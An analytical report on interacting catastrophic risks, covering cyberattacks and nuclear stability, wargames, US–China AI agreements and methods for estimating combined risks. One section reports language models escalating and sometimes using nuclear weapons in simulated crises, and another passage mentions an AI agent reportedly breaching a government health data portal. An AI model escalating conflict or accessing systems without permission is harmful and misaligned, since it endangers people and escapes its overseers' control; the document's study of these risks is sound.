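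Some actions in a crisis are hard or impossible to reverse. A state cannot undo a missile strike, and a leader who withdraws a public accusation may look weak. If one state bombs another because of a false alarm and the victim retaliates, correcting the original error may no longer be enough to stop the fighting, because the victim is responding to a real attack.

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) distinguishes three ways a crisis could end in nuclear use. In deliberate escalation, a leader chooses nuclear weapons to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. In inadvertent escalation, a conventional war that nobody planned to turn nuclear threatens a state's nuclear forces, and that state uses them. In an accident, a failure such as a misunderstood order or a faulty safety mechanism leads to nuclear use that nobody decided on.

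Schneider, a political scientist, argues that the design of military networks affects which of these is most likely. If many functions depend on one command centre, a state may be tempted to use its weapons before an enemy disables the centre. Complicated and shared networks make inadvertent or accidental use more likely. She considers attacks that destroy leaders' trust in their data the most dangerous for escalation. This fits the Federation's account, since a leader can discount a sensor known to be broken but has nothing to check a warning against if every sensor is in doubt.

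### Spider Web, Viasat and the fighting over Kashmir

Entanglement means that nuclear and non-nuclear missions share sensors, communications or weapons, so an attack on one threatens the other. For example, a satellite that detects missile launches can warn of both conventional and nuclear attacks. An enemy might blind it to help conventional missiles get through, but its owner would also lose warning of a nuclear attack and might suspect that one was coming.

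The Ukrainian drone raid of 1 June 2025, known as Operation Spider Web, is a clear recent example of a conventional attack damaging nuclear forces, because some of the bombers it disabled could carry both conventional and nuclear weapons. At $5,000 each, the 117 drones would have cost less than $600,000, compared with estimated damage of $7 billion. Wan's estimate that the raid disabled 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers is rough because it comes from the Russian site Pravda.ru. American officials told Reuters that the raid had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten.

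Wan points out that Russia had to judge whether Western governments had helped with the raid, and whether Ukraine had meant to weaken Russia's nuclear forces. Ukraine reportedly didn't tell Washington beforehand. Seven months earlier, Russia had changed its nuclear policy to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear one. The policy also covers attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond. Moscow could have tried to apply either provision to the raid, but it answered with conventional strikes on Ukraine. One likely reason is that most of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons are on land-based missiles and submarines, so losing a dozen bombers did not threaten its ability to retaliate. Restraint would have been much harder after a raid on the submarines.

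Hackers attacked the satellite company Viasat about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, disabling tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to one of its satellites. The Ukrainian military was probably the target, but the attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days later.

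The Viasat attack was a case of entanglement between military and civilian users, and nothing suggests that it affected nuclear forces. It did reach members of NATO, which had said that a serious cyberattack could trigger its promise of collective defence, but no member invoked that promise. The same technique would have been far more dangerous against a satellite network that carried nuclear warnings or orders.

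The India–Pakistan crisis of 2025 spread between domains through false information. Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April, and on 7 May India struck what it said were terrorist bases in Pakistan. During the four days of fighting that followed, mainstream media on both sides carried AI-generated content and false stories about strikes on strategic targets and captured territory. India's chief of defence staff said the armed forces had spent 15% of their time countering fake news.

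Wan believes this disinformation could easily have prolonged the conflict and possibly led to a direct nuclear confrontation. That seems somewhat too strong. The false stories clearly took up officers' time and probably made compromise less popular, but there doesn't seem to be public evidence that either government changed a military decision because of them. Both had their own radars, pilots and satellites. A fake that imitated those sources would be more dangerous than one shown on television.

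None of the three cases led to the use of a nuclear weapon. In the first two, Russia's direct opponent in the war had no nuclear weapons, so those cases are a limited guide to what would happen if one nuclear-armed state disabled another's forces.

### A hypothetical outbreak during a standoff

No outbreak of unknown origin is known to have started a military confrontation. The following scenario is hypothetical.

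Two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, have sent warships to a disputed strait. An unfamiliar fever appears among the crews at A's main submarine base, and doctors can't tell whether it is natural. In the same week, criminals happen to attack the base hospital's computers with ransomware. A's ministers suspect that B is responsible for both.

A laboratory investigation might take months, but every day more of country A's sailors fall ill and fewer of its submarines can leave port. A therefore sends its healthy crews to sea early and moves its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect its ability to retaliate. It keeps the illness secret to avoid revealing a weakness. Country B sees only that A is dispersing its nuclear weapons, and puts its own forces on alert. A takes this as confirmation that B caused the outbreak, and bombs a laboratory in B where it suspects the disease was made. The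 laboratory was making vaccines, and the bombing kills citizens of B, which gives B a reason to retaliate.

All four mechanisms appear here, but several things could interrupt them. Disease spreads over days, so the leaders would have more time to talk than a missile warning allows. A contagious disease might soon infect B's own people, which would make a deliberate attack look less likely. A could also tell B about the outbreak before moving its missiles, although it would have to admit that its submarines were in trouble.

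Parts of the scenario have happened. In March 2020, COVID-19 broke out on the American aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt, infecting 1,271 of its roughly 4,800 crew and keeping the ship at Guam for about two months. An outbreak can therefore put a major warship out of action without an enemy attack. That same month, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Neither event led to a military confrontation, but the United States and China were not close to war at the time.

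### Human players in a cyber-nuclear crisis

Wargames let researchers repeat a crisis with one detail changed, which they can't do with a real one. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a series of games in which 580 players managed a fictional crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a team could hack into its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable to hacking.

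| | Own command system secure | Own command system vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| No way into the rival's system | Neither side's weakness matters | The team has reason to fear attack |
| A way into the rival's system | The team may feel confident | The team may feel both confident and afraid |

In the games, uncertainty and fear about hacking gave players no immediate incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. This result does not support the theory that a state with a vulnerable command system will use its nuclear weapons early, before an enemy can disable them.

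The larger danger came from teams that could hack their rival's command system, because confidence made them more inclined to mount aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. In a real war, the hack might fail, or the rival might conclude that it was about to lose its weapons and use the ones it had left. Vulnerable teams were also drawn to automation, or to authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with their leaders. Both can preserve a state's ability to retaliate, but they also make accidental or unauthorised use more likely.

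The wargame results count against a simple version of the shortened-time argument, in which frightened leaders rush to launch. They support the concern that a crisis can spread from one domain to another, since a cyber advantage encouraged attacks on nuclear forces. However, wargame players don't have to live with the consequences of their choices, so they may be bolder or more careful than they would be in office. The results are therefore more reliable for comparing versions of the game than for estimating how often real leaders would make a particular choice.

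### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have also had AI language models play the leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated a world of eight countries, all controlled by the same model in each simulation. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in three settings: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and the countries could choose from 27 actions, from negotiating to using nuclear weapons.

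All five language models escalated in at least some simulations, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their forces, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour was the most erratic. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

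In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, reports 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders, two to a game. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for the battlefield, but full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, and threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more when there was a deadline.

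Nuclear-armed states have been through many crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon, so the simulated leaders clearly don't behave like real ones, and the 95% shouldn't be read as a forecast. The models can't die, don't answer to voters or generals, and were trained on a great deal of fiction and theory about nuclear war. Researchers also choose the rules and the available actions, and a game that offers many degrees of escalation may encourage players to try them. Running more games would reduce the role of chance but wouldn't fix these problems.

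*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models simulating the same teams. The overall pattern of choices was fairly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and they differed from people in particular decisions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The simulated discussions were also unrealistically harmonious, which makes the models a poor substitute for a cabinet whose members may stubbornly disagree.

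These experiments are more informative about what an AI adviser might recommend than about how governments would act on their own. If a military asks a model for options in a crisis, the model's tendency to escalate is important even if no government would behave that way unaided. Testing that danger would require games in which people make the decisions and only some of them receive AI advice.

### Evidence that crises stay contained

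Most analyses that Schneider reviews conclude that cyber operations make nuclear use more likely. But a second group of scholars, who study how states have responded to cyberattacks, finds little evidence of escalation. They suggest this is because cyberattacks provoke less emotion than bombs and give leaders an option between doing nothing and using force. They add that a state that attacks may suffer too, because military and civilian networks depend on one another.

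A crisis can become less violent when it moves from one domain to another, as plausibly happened in June 2019. After Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump approved airstrikes and then called them off. American officials said that the United States carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead. Survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Schneider also found that Americans were less willing to use force in response to a cyberattack than in response to a conventional attack with the same effects.

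The record of past cyberattacks is good evidence against the idea that every serious cyberattack risks a war. It is much weaker evidence about attacks on nuclear command systems, because no nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have disabled another's during a crisis. Schneider criticizes much of the writing on this subject for relying on unfounded assumptions about what hackers can do and how leaders would react. That criticism applies to confident claims that such attacks would not escalate as well as to confident claims that they would.

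In their introduction to the 2026 *Texas National Security Review* roundtable to which Schneider contributed, Trinkunas and Lin suggest that AI could also help analysts pick out real signals from a mass of data. In the earlier example, if AI cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5%, officials who treated a flagged event in a crisis as an attack would be wrong one time in 21 instead of one in six.

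Better information can also show leaders that they do not need to respond urgently. Days after the invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on what he called a special combat duty regime. American officials said they saw no change in Russia's forces that required a change in their own, and the United States postponed a missile test to avoid a misunderstanding. Without reliable intelligence, American leaders would have found it much harder to respond so calmly.

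But the same sensors could help a state find its rival's mobile missiles and submarines. If the rival fears losing them, it may plan to launch sooner or give local commanders more authority. Trinkunas and Lin also note that there have been too few nuclear crises to train an AI system on, so developers may have to use invented ones. Such a system could be very good at spotting tanks but unreliable at judging whether a leader intends to start a nuclear war.

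The war in Ukraine may be an example of the "stability-instability paradox", in which rivals feel able to fight at lower levels because both fear nuclear war. Russia invaded and Western countries armed Ukraine, but neither side used nuclear weapons. Trinkunas and Lin add that Russian nuclear threats slowed American arms deliveries, and that Ukraine responded by developing more of its own drones and missiles. Nuclear deterrence may therefore have encouraged the kind of long-range warfare that later damaged Russia's nuclear bombers.

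### Hotlines and limits on cyberattacks

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis had taken hours to get through. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington launched aircraft to help it and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying. The aircraft could also have attacked Soviet ships, so the message gave Soviet commanders an innocent explanation before they had to guess.

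The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 stopped after the two armies' directors of operations spoke by phone. Governments still dispute how much outside mediation contributed. But direct lines between governments help only if both sides answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

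Hotlines mainly address misinterpretation, and they can give leaders more time. They can't prove that a message is true. A state that had attacked deliberately would also call the attack an accident, so the caller may need to share evidence.

Wan recommends updating older agreements on military encounters to cover cyberspace and other new domains. Norway and Russia set a precedent in 2021 when they revised their agreement on incidents at sea to include remotely operated deep-sea vehicles. Russia and the United States also held initial discussions that year on putting nuclear command systems off limits to cyber operations.

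Such a promise would address the danger seen in the wargames, where teams were too confident about hacking a rival's nuclear command. It would be hard to verify, since an intruder who is only spying may look much like one who is preparing an attack. Still, it could make any intrusion harder to explain and might give cautious officials an argument against attempting one.

### Human control and the US–China channel

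In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and Donald Trump may have since gone further. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

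China's account is less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting AI to always remain under human control, but doesn't mention military operations. The two accounts are compatible, but that doesn't show that China agreed to Bessent's wording. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports a separate joint declaration in which Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

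Human control helps prevent irreversible actions by requiring a person to approve the last step. It does less to prevent misinterpretation, because that person may see only what the machines show. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov disregarded a false alarm from the Soviet early-warning system because he doubted it. Someone with two minutes to decide and a more convincing warning might believe it. A useful rule would therefore also have to protect the person's time to check the warning and right to refuse approval.

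The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives both official versions of the announcement, which are almost the same except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments also created a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

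On 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he also suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The dialogue could therefore cover most of the hazards in this report, although the announced incident channel is only for AI.

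The practical details were still unclear in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. There seems to be no public report since then that the channel has carried a warning or that the dialogue has held a separate session.

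In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says an alert might follow if an autonomous agent got into computers in either country without permission. This is realistic, since VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals, and the same could happen in China. Triolo thinks each government would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents at home, because it can't warn another country about an incident it hasn't heard of.

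The two governments would also have to agree on a threshold for alerts. If it is too low, officials may receive so many trivial alerts that they stop paying attention. If it is too high, the other side may notice an intrusion and draw its own conclusions before the first alert arrives. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. An intrusion into such a system might do no visible damage, so a threshold based only on harm could exclude the incidents that leaders most need to discuss.

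Politics may keep the incident channel modest. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. An incident channel is probably easier to agree on because neither country would have to slow its AI work. But each would have to admit embarrassing failures to a rival, quite possibly before knowing how bad those failures are.

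## What catastrophic-risk analysis says about interacting risks

A government's spending on hotlines, vaccine factories and hospital backups should depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Researchers have mostly tried to estimate these one hazard at a time. That works well for asteroid strikes, which war doesn't make more likely, but much less well for hazards that can trigger one another.

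### Ord's list

The best-known list of separate hazards comes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord gives his own estimates of the chance that each hazard causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. They include:

| Hazard | Chance within a century |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with human ones | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
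| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All existential risks together | 1 in 6 |

These are personal judgements, and Ord says each could easily be three times too high or too low. They allow for the possibility that humanity makes a serious effort to reduce the risks. The figure for nuclear war is low partly because it leaves out wars from which humanity would recover.

The risks on Ord's full list add up to about 20%, but his overall estimate is 1 in 6, or about 17%. He explains that the difference is partly to avoid false precision and partly because risks can't simply be added together.

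Ord deals with interaction mainly through what he calls risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily causing one directly. His main example is war between great powers. Countries at war might release AI systems before testing them properly, or develop biological weapons they would not otherwise pursue. He guesses that the prospect of such a war effectively adds more than one percentage point to the total risk over the century, at least ten times his figure for nuclear war itself. Keeping the peace may therefore be one way to make AI safe, though someone who read only the table might conclude that peace matters far less than AI safety.

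### Sorting hazards by what they break

Shahar Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, start from the damage instead of the hazard. They ask which critical system a disaster would disrupt, how the harm would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or contain it. For example, dust from a large asteroid impact might spread through the atmosphere and block enough sunlight to ruin the world's food supply.

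The same three questions can be asked about the hazards discussed so far. The answers here are only illustrations:

| Hazard | Critical systems | How it spreads | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Health care, and the workers behind food and power | From person to person | Detection comes too late |
| Self-spreading malware | Computer networks, and the hospitals and power stations that use them | From machine to machine | Users don't install patches |
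| Nuclear war | Cities, and food supplies if smoke blocks sunlight | Through retaliation, then the atmosphere | Leaders misread a warning |

Hospitals are at risk in the first two rows, so a hospital that can work without its network is better prepared for both hazards. An ordinary list of hazards would not show this overlap. Avin and colleagues argue that such shared factors deserve priority. The method's weakness is that it gives no probabilities. It can show that a pandemic and a cyberattack would damage the same hospitals, but not how likely they are to happen together.

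Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, also include the failure of critical global systems in their definition of a global catastrophe. One chapter argues that the risk from volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts is growing because society is becoming larger and more complex. A hazard can therefore become more dangerous without becoming more frequent.

### Many attackers, or a reason to strike first

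Nick Bostrom focuses more on who could cause a catastrophe and why. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he suggests that technology may eventually reach a point where civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

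Two of his types of vulnerability matter most for deterrence:

- In type 1, which he calls "easy nukes", a technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. Even if hardly anyone wants to, somebody eventually will.
- In type 2a, or "safe first strike", powerful actors such as states can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to use that power, perhaps because striking first is safer than waiting.

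Type 2b also involves many actors, but each does only slight damage, as with greenhouse gas emissions, and none of them needs to want a disaster. Type 0 covers technologies with a danger that nobody foresaw.

The risk in type 1 depends heavily on how many people are able to cause a catastrophe. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do it that year is about 0.1% with 1,000 such people, 9.5% with 100,000 and 63% with a million. Threats of retaliation do little to deter people who expect to die anyway, so Bostrom looks to much stronger preventive policing, possibly including mass surveillance.

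Biology does not seem to have reached this point, and the trial of novices using mid-2025 AI models found no clear benefit. Preparing for that point would carry its own risks. The economist Robin Hanson worries that stronger global government could become a single point of failure, like the shared computer network in the earlier example of three defences.

Secure second-strike forces largely solved the Type 2a problem during the Cold War. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also uses this example.

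Bostrom's typology sorts technologies by the danger they pose, but two types of danger could also interact. A capability that spreads to many actors could give a powerful state a new reason to strike first. For example, a small group might release a disease during a crisis, and a government might blame its nuclear rival. Cheap drones might also let many more states damage nuclear forces, as Ukraine did in 2025, which would make nuclear states more nervous about waiting to strike.

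### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

American security agencies often use a simpler tool, which the Federation of American Scientists adopts for its analysis of AI:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might do harm, with their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence is the resulting damage. If threat is a 2% chance of an attack each year, vulnerability is a 50% chance that it succeeds, and a success would kill a million people, the risk is

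0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths a year

The formula is useful because it separates risk into three factors, each of which can be reduced. The Federation gives the example of polio, where vaccination greatly reduced the risk even though the virus still exists. It also thinks AI could increase all three factors at once. If each doubled, the risk would be eight times as large.

But multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, and they aren't when the attacker is intelligent. The Federation warns that the formula is a rule of thumb, since attackers adapt to defences. In the deterrence example, better defences cut an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2, and the attacker gave up. Vulnerability fell by 60% but threat fell to zero, so the formula with a fixed threat would have greatly understated the value of the defences. If the attacker had moved to another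 target instead, the formula would have overstated their value.

Using averages can also give the wrong answer. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticises the formula for ignoring correlations between its factors. Suppose that over many years the chance of an attack averages 10% a year and the chance that it would succeed averages 50%. The formula gives a 5% chance of a successful attack. Now suppose that a country is vulnerable only half the time:

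| | Chance of success in weak years | Chance of success in strong years | Average chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers ignore the difference (10% chance of attack every year) | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Attackers prefer weak years (18% and 2%) | 90% | 10% | 8.2% |
| Attackers prefer strong years (2% and 18%) | 90% | 10% | 1.8% |

The averages are the same in all three rows. The middle row is the most worrying for interacting risks, because an attacker who waits for a pandemic would create this kind of correlation. Brown and Cox (2011) similarly argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an attacker who waits for a good opportunity is more likely to succeed than one who attacks at once, so nobody can estimate an attack's chance of success without some idea of how long the attacker is willing to wait.

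Publishing an estimate of a risk can change the risk. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads the ranking might avoid the top two because defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, and so choose the third. Another attacker might trust the experts and choose whichever attack they think is most likely to succeed. The experts would then be right whatever they put at the top, and a list in random order would have predicted the attack just as well.

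Keeping the analysis secret solves only part of the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In the main example from Brown and Cox, an attacker chooses between city A, where an attack has a 30% chance of succeeding, and city B, where it has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the city has no extra protection. The defender can protect one city heavily, cutting the toll there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting it to 200,000 in either.

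B looks like the obvious city to protect. This is correct if the attacker knows no more than the defender. But suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. Then the expected number of lives saved is:

- 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 from protecting B heavily
- 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 from protecting both lightly

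The better choice depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox recommend a defence that does tolerably well across all plausible possibilities. Cox similarly favours models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each defence before choosing one.

Brown and Cox also suggest that better-informed attackers can be less of a threat, because they won't launch attacks they know will fail. But in their example, the better-informed attacker succeeds more often. An attacker who can research both cities attacks 72% of the time and always succeeds, while one who can't research either always attacks B and succeeds 60% of the time.

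These deliberately simple, invented examples prove that the formula can mislead, but not that it usually does. It also causes fewer problems with natural outbreaks and accidents because, unlike attackers, they don't adapt to risk assessments.

### What the experts estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part over three rounds. For each of 24 risks, those who said they had relevant expertise divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause in the following five years.

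| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030, with current practices | With pragmatic, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |

With current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Even with the extra measures, none fell below 5%.

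In this survey, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm to things like democracy or privacy. A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone. A million deaths is one person in 8,000. The usual threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of 10% of the world's population, is 800 times higher, and Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is 1,200 times higher. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so losing half of it for a decade would cost at least $500 trillion, or 5,000 times the survey's financial threshold.

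Saeri and colleagues report average answers, which a few very worried experts can raise. If nine experts say 5% and one says 95%, the average is 14%, although the typical answer is 5%. This could matter a lot because the experts disagreed most about the chance of extreme outcomes.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, used a much stricter definition in a 2022 tournament. It asked for the chance that a hazard would kill at least 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100. The 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. Their median answers were:

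| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts thought an AI catastrophe was almost six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and they thought extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times as likely. Participants had months to discuss their reasons and could earn money by persuading others, but the gap over AI hardly narrowed.

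The superforecasters' proven record comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a record on catastrophes in 2100. They also did poorly at forecasting AI progress. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups expected slower progress, but that does not show that either was wrong about how dangerous the progress would be.

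The Institute also asked experts directly about one interaction in a 2025 survey. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, the chance would be 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. With strong safeguards on AI models and DNA orders, the experts expected the annual figure to fall back to 0.4%. Most of them had expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a test earlier in 2025 suggested that it already had. These answers are still opinions, but the question at least makes the link between AI and biology explicit.

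The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the evidence but gives no probability of catastrophe. It notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. It finds that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, but that it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. The report came out in February, before the agent incidents of July.

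The report also describes an "evidence dilemma". As the Federation of American Scientists summarises it, governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early, but if they wait for good evidence, the harm may be difficult to reverse.

### Why the estimates can't simply be added

The estimates for the separate risks can't be added up to get the total probability of a catastrophe. Even with extra measures, the Delphi experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. These would add up to at least 120%, and a probability can't exceed 100%.

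Part of the problem is double counting. A biological weapon made with AI help could count under both "dangerous AI capabilities" (21.5%) and "weapons and cyberattacks" (21.0%). If every catastrophe in the second category also belongs to the first, the chance of at least one is 21.5%. If the two never happen together, it is 42.5%, and if they are independent, it is about 38%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about joint probabilities, and they warn against reading their results as a high chance of at least one catastrophe.

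Ignoring links between risks causes a different error. A link can make two disasters far more likely to happen together while hardly changing the chance of either, as in the earlier example of an outbreak and a cyberattack. Suppose two disasters each have a 10% chance of happening this decade. Either alone would kill a million people, but both together would kill 10 million because each would hinder the response to the other.

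| How the disasters are related | At least one happens | Both happen | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 20% | 0% | 200,000 |
| They are independent | 19% | 1% | 280,000 |
| They are strongly linked | 12% | 8% | 840,000 |

Strong links between risks make a decade with no disaster more likely, because disasters tend to fall in the same decades. But they also make the expected death toll more than four times as high as simple addition would give. Adding up the risks can therefore overstate the chance of a catastrophe while understating the expected harm.

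Better estimates would need more questions like the Forecasting Research Institute's about how likely an epidemic would be if AI reached a certain level. Researchers could ask experts how likely a major cyberattack would be during a severe pandemic, and how many more people would die if both happened. They would have to choose which risks to pair, since 24 risks make 276 possible pairs. Many pairs, such as toxic content and environmental harm, probably matter little for deterrence.

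### The sceptical case

Sceptics have good reason to question who answers these surveys. Saeri and colleagues recruited some experts through a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people invited directly or through other participants, 163 (about 20%) completed the survey. People who worry about AI risk are probably more likely to study it and to spend hours answering questions about it. If the 20% who answered put a risk at 21%, and the other 80% would have said 5%, the average across everyone invited would be about 8%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that experts rated risks in their own fields, where they may be especially concerned. Even 8% over five years would be a serious risk, so self-selection is a better reason to lower the estimates than to ignore them.

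Governments have also long spent too much on frightening possibilities. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* examines the more than $1 trillion that the United States added to domestic security spending in the decade after the 11 September 2001 attacks. It argues that officials focused on worst cases and added probabilities when they should have multiplied them. To justify their cost, the extra measures would have had to stop 1,667 attacks a year, each doing about $100 million of damage. This argument is strong for ordinary terrorism but weaker for a disaster that might kill millions, because preventing one could justify decades of spending that otherwise seemed wasted.

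The complaint about multiplication is the more important one for interacting risks. A scenario in which terrorists use AI to make a virus, disable a hospital network and set off a war has many steps, and all of them have to happen. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole scenario has a chance of

0.5⁷ = 0.0078

or about 0.8%. Extra detail can make such a story more convincing, although every added step makes it less likely.

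*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets out scenarios step by step so that people can examine each link and look for ways to break it. But the simplest version can leave out interactions. Chin classifies the risk of AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as having one attacker, a direct path to harm, and effects mostly confined to those involved, though the last label fits contagious disease badly. Chin recognises that other risks follow less direct paths, where small failures combine and feed back on one another.

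Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can also understate the risk. Each step's probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened. A group that has managed to make a virus is probably well funded and determined, so it is more likely than an average group to complete the next step. If the first of the seven steps has a 50% chance and each later one has an 80% chance, the scenario's probability is 13%, compared with 0.8% if every step has a 50% chance.

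There may also be many paths to a catastrophe. If there were 50 independent paths, each with about a 0.8% chance of leading to disaster, the overall chance of disaster would be about 32%. Nobody knows how many realistic paths there are, and people can always imagine more. The paths probably aren't independent either. If all 50 share the same first two steps, such as someone having both the motive and the skill, the overall chance falls to about 20%.

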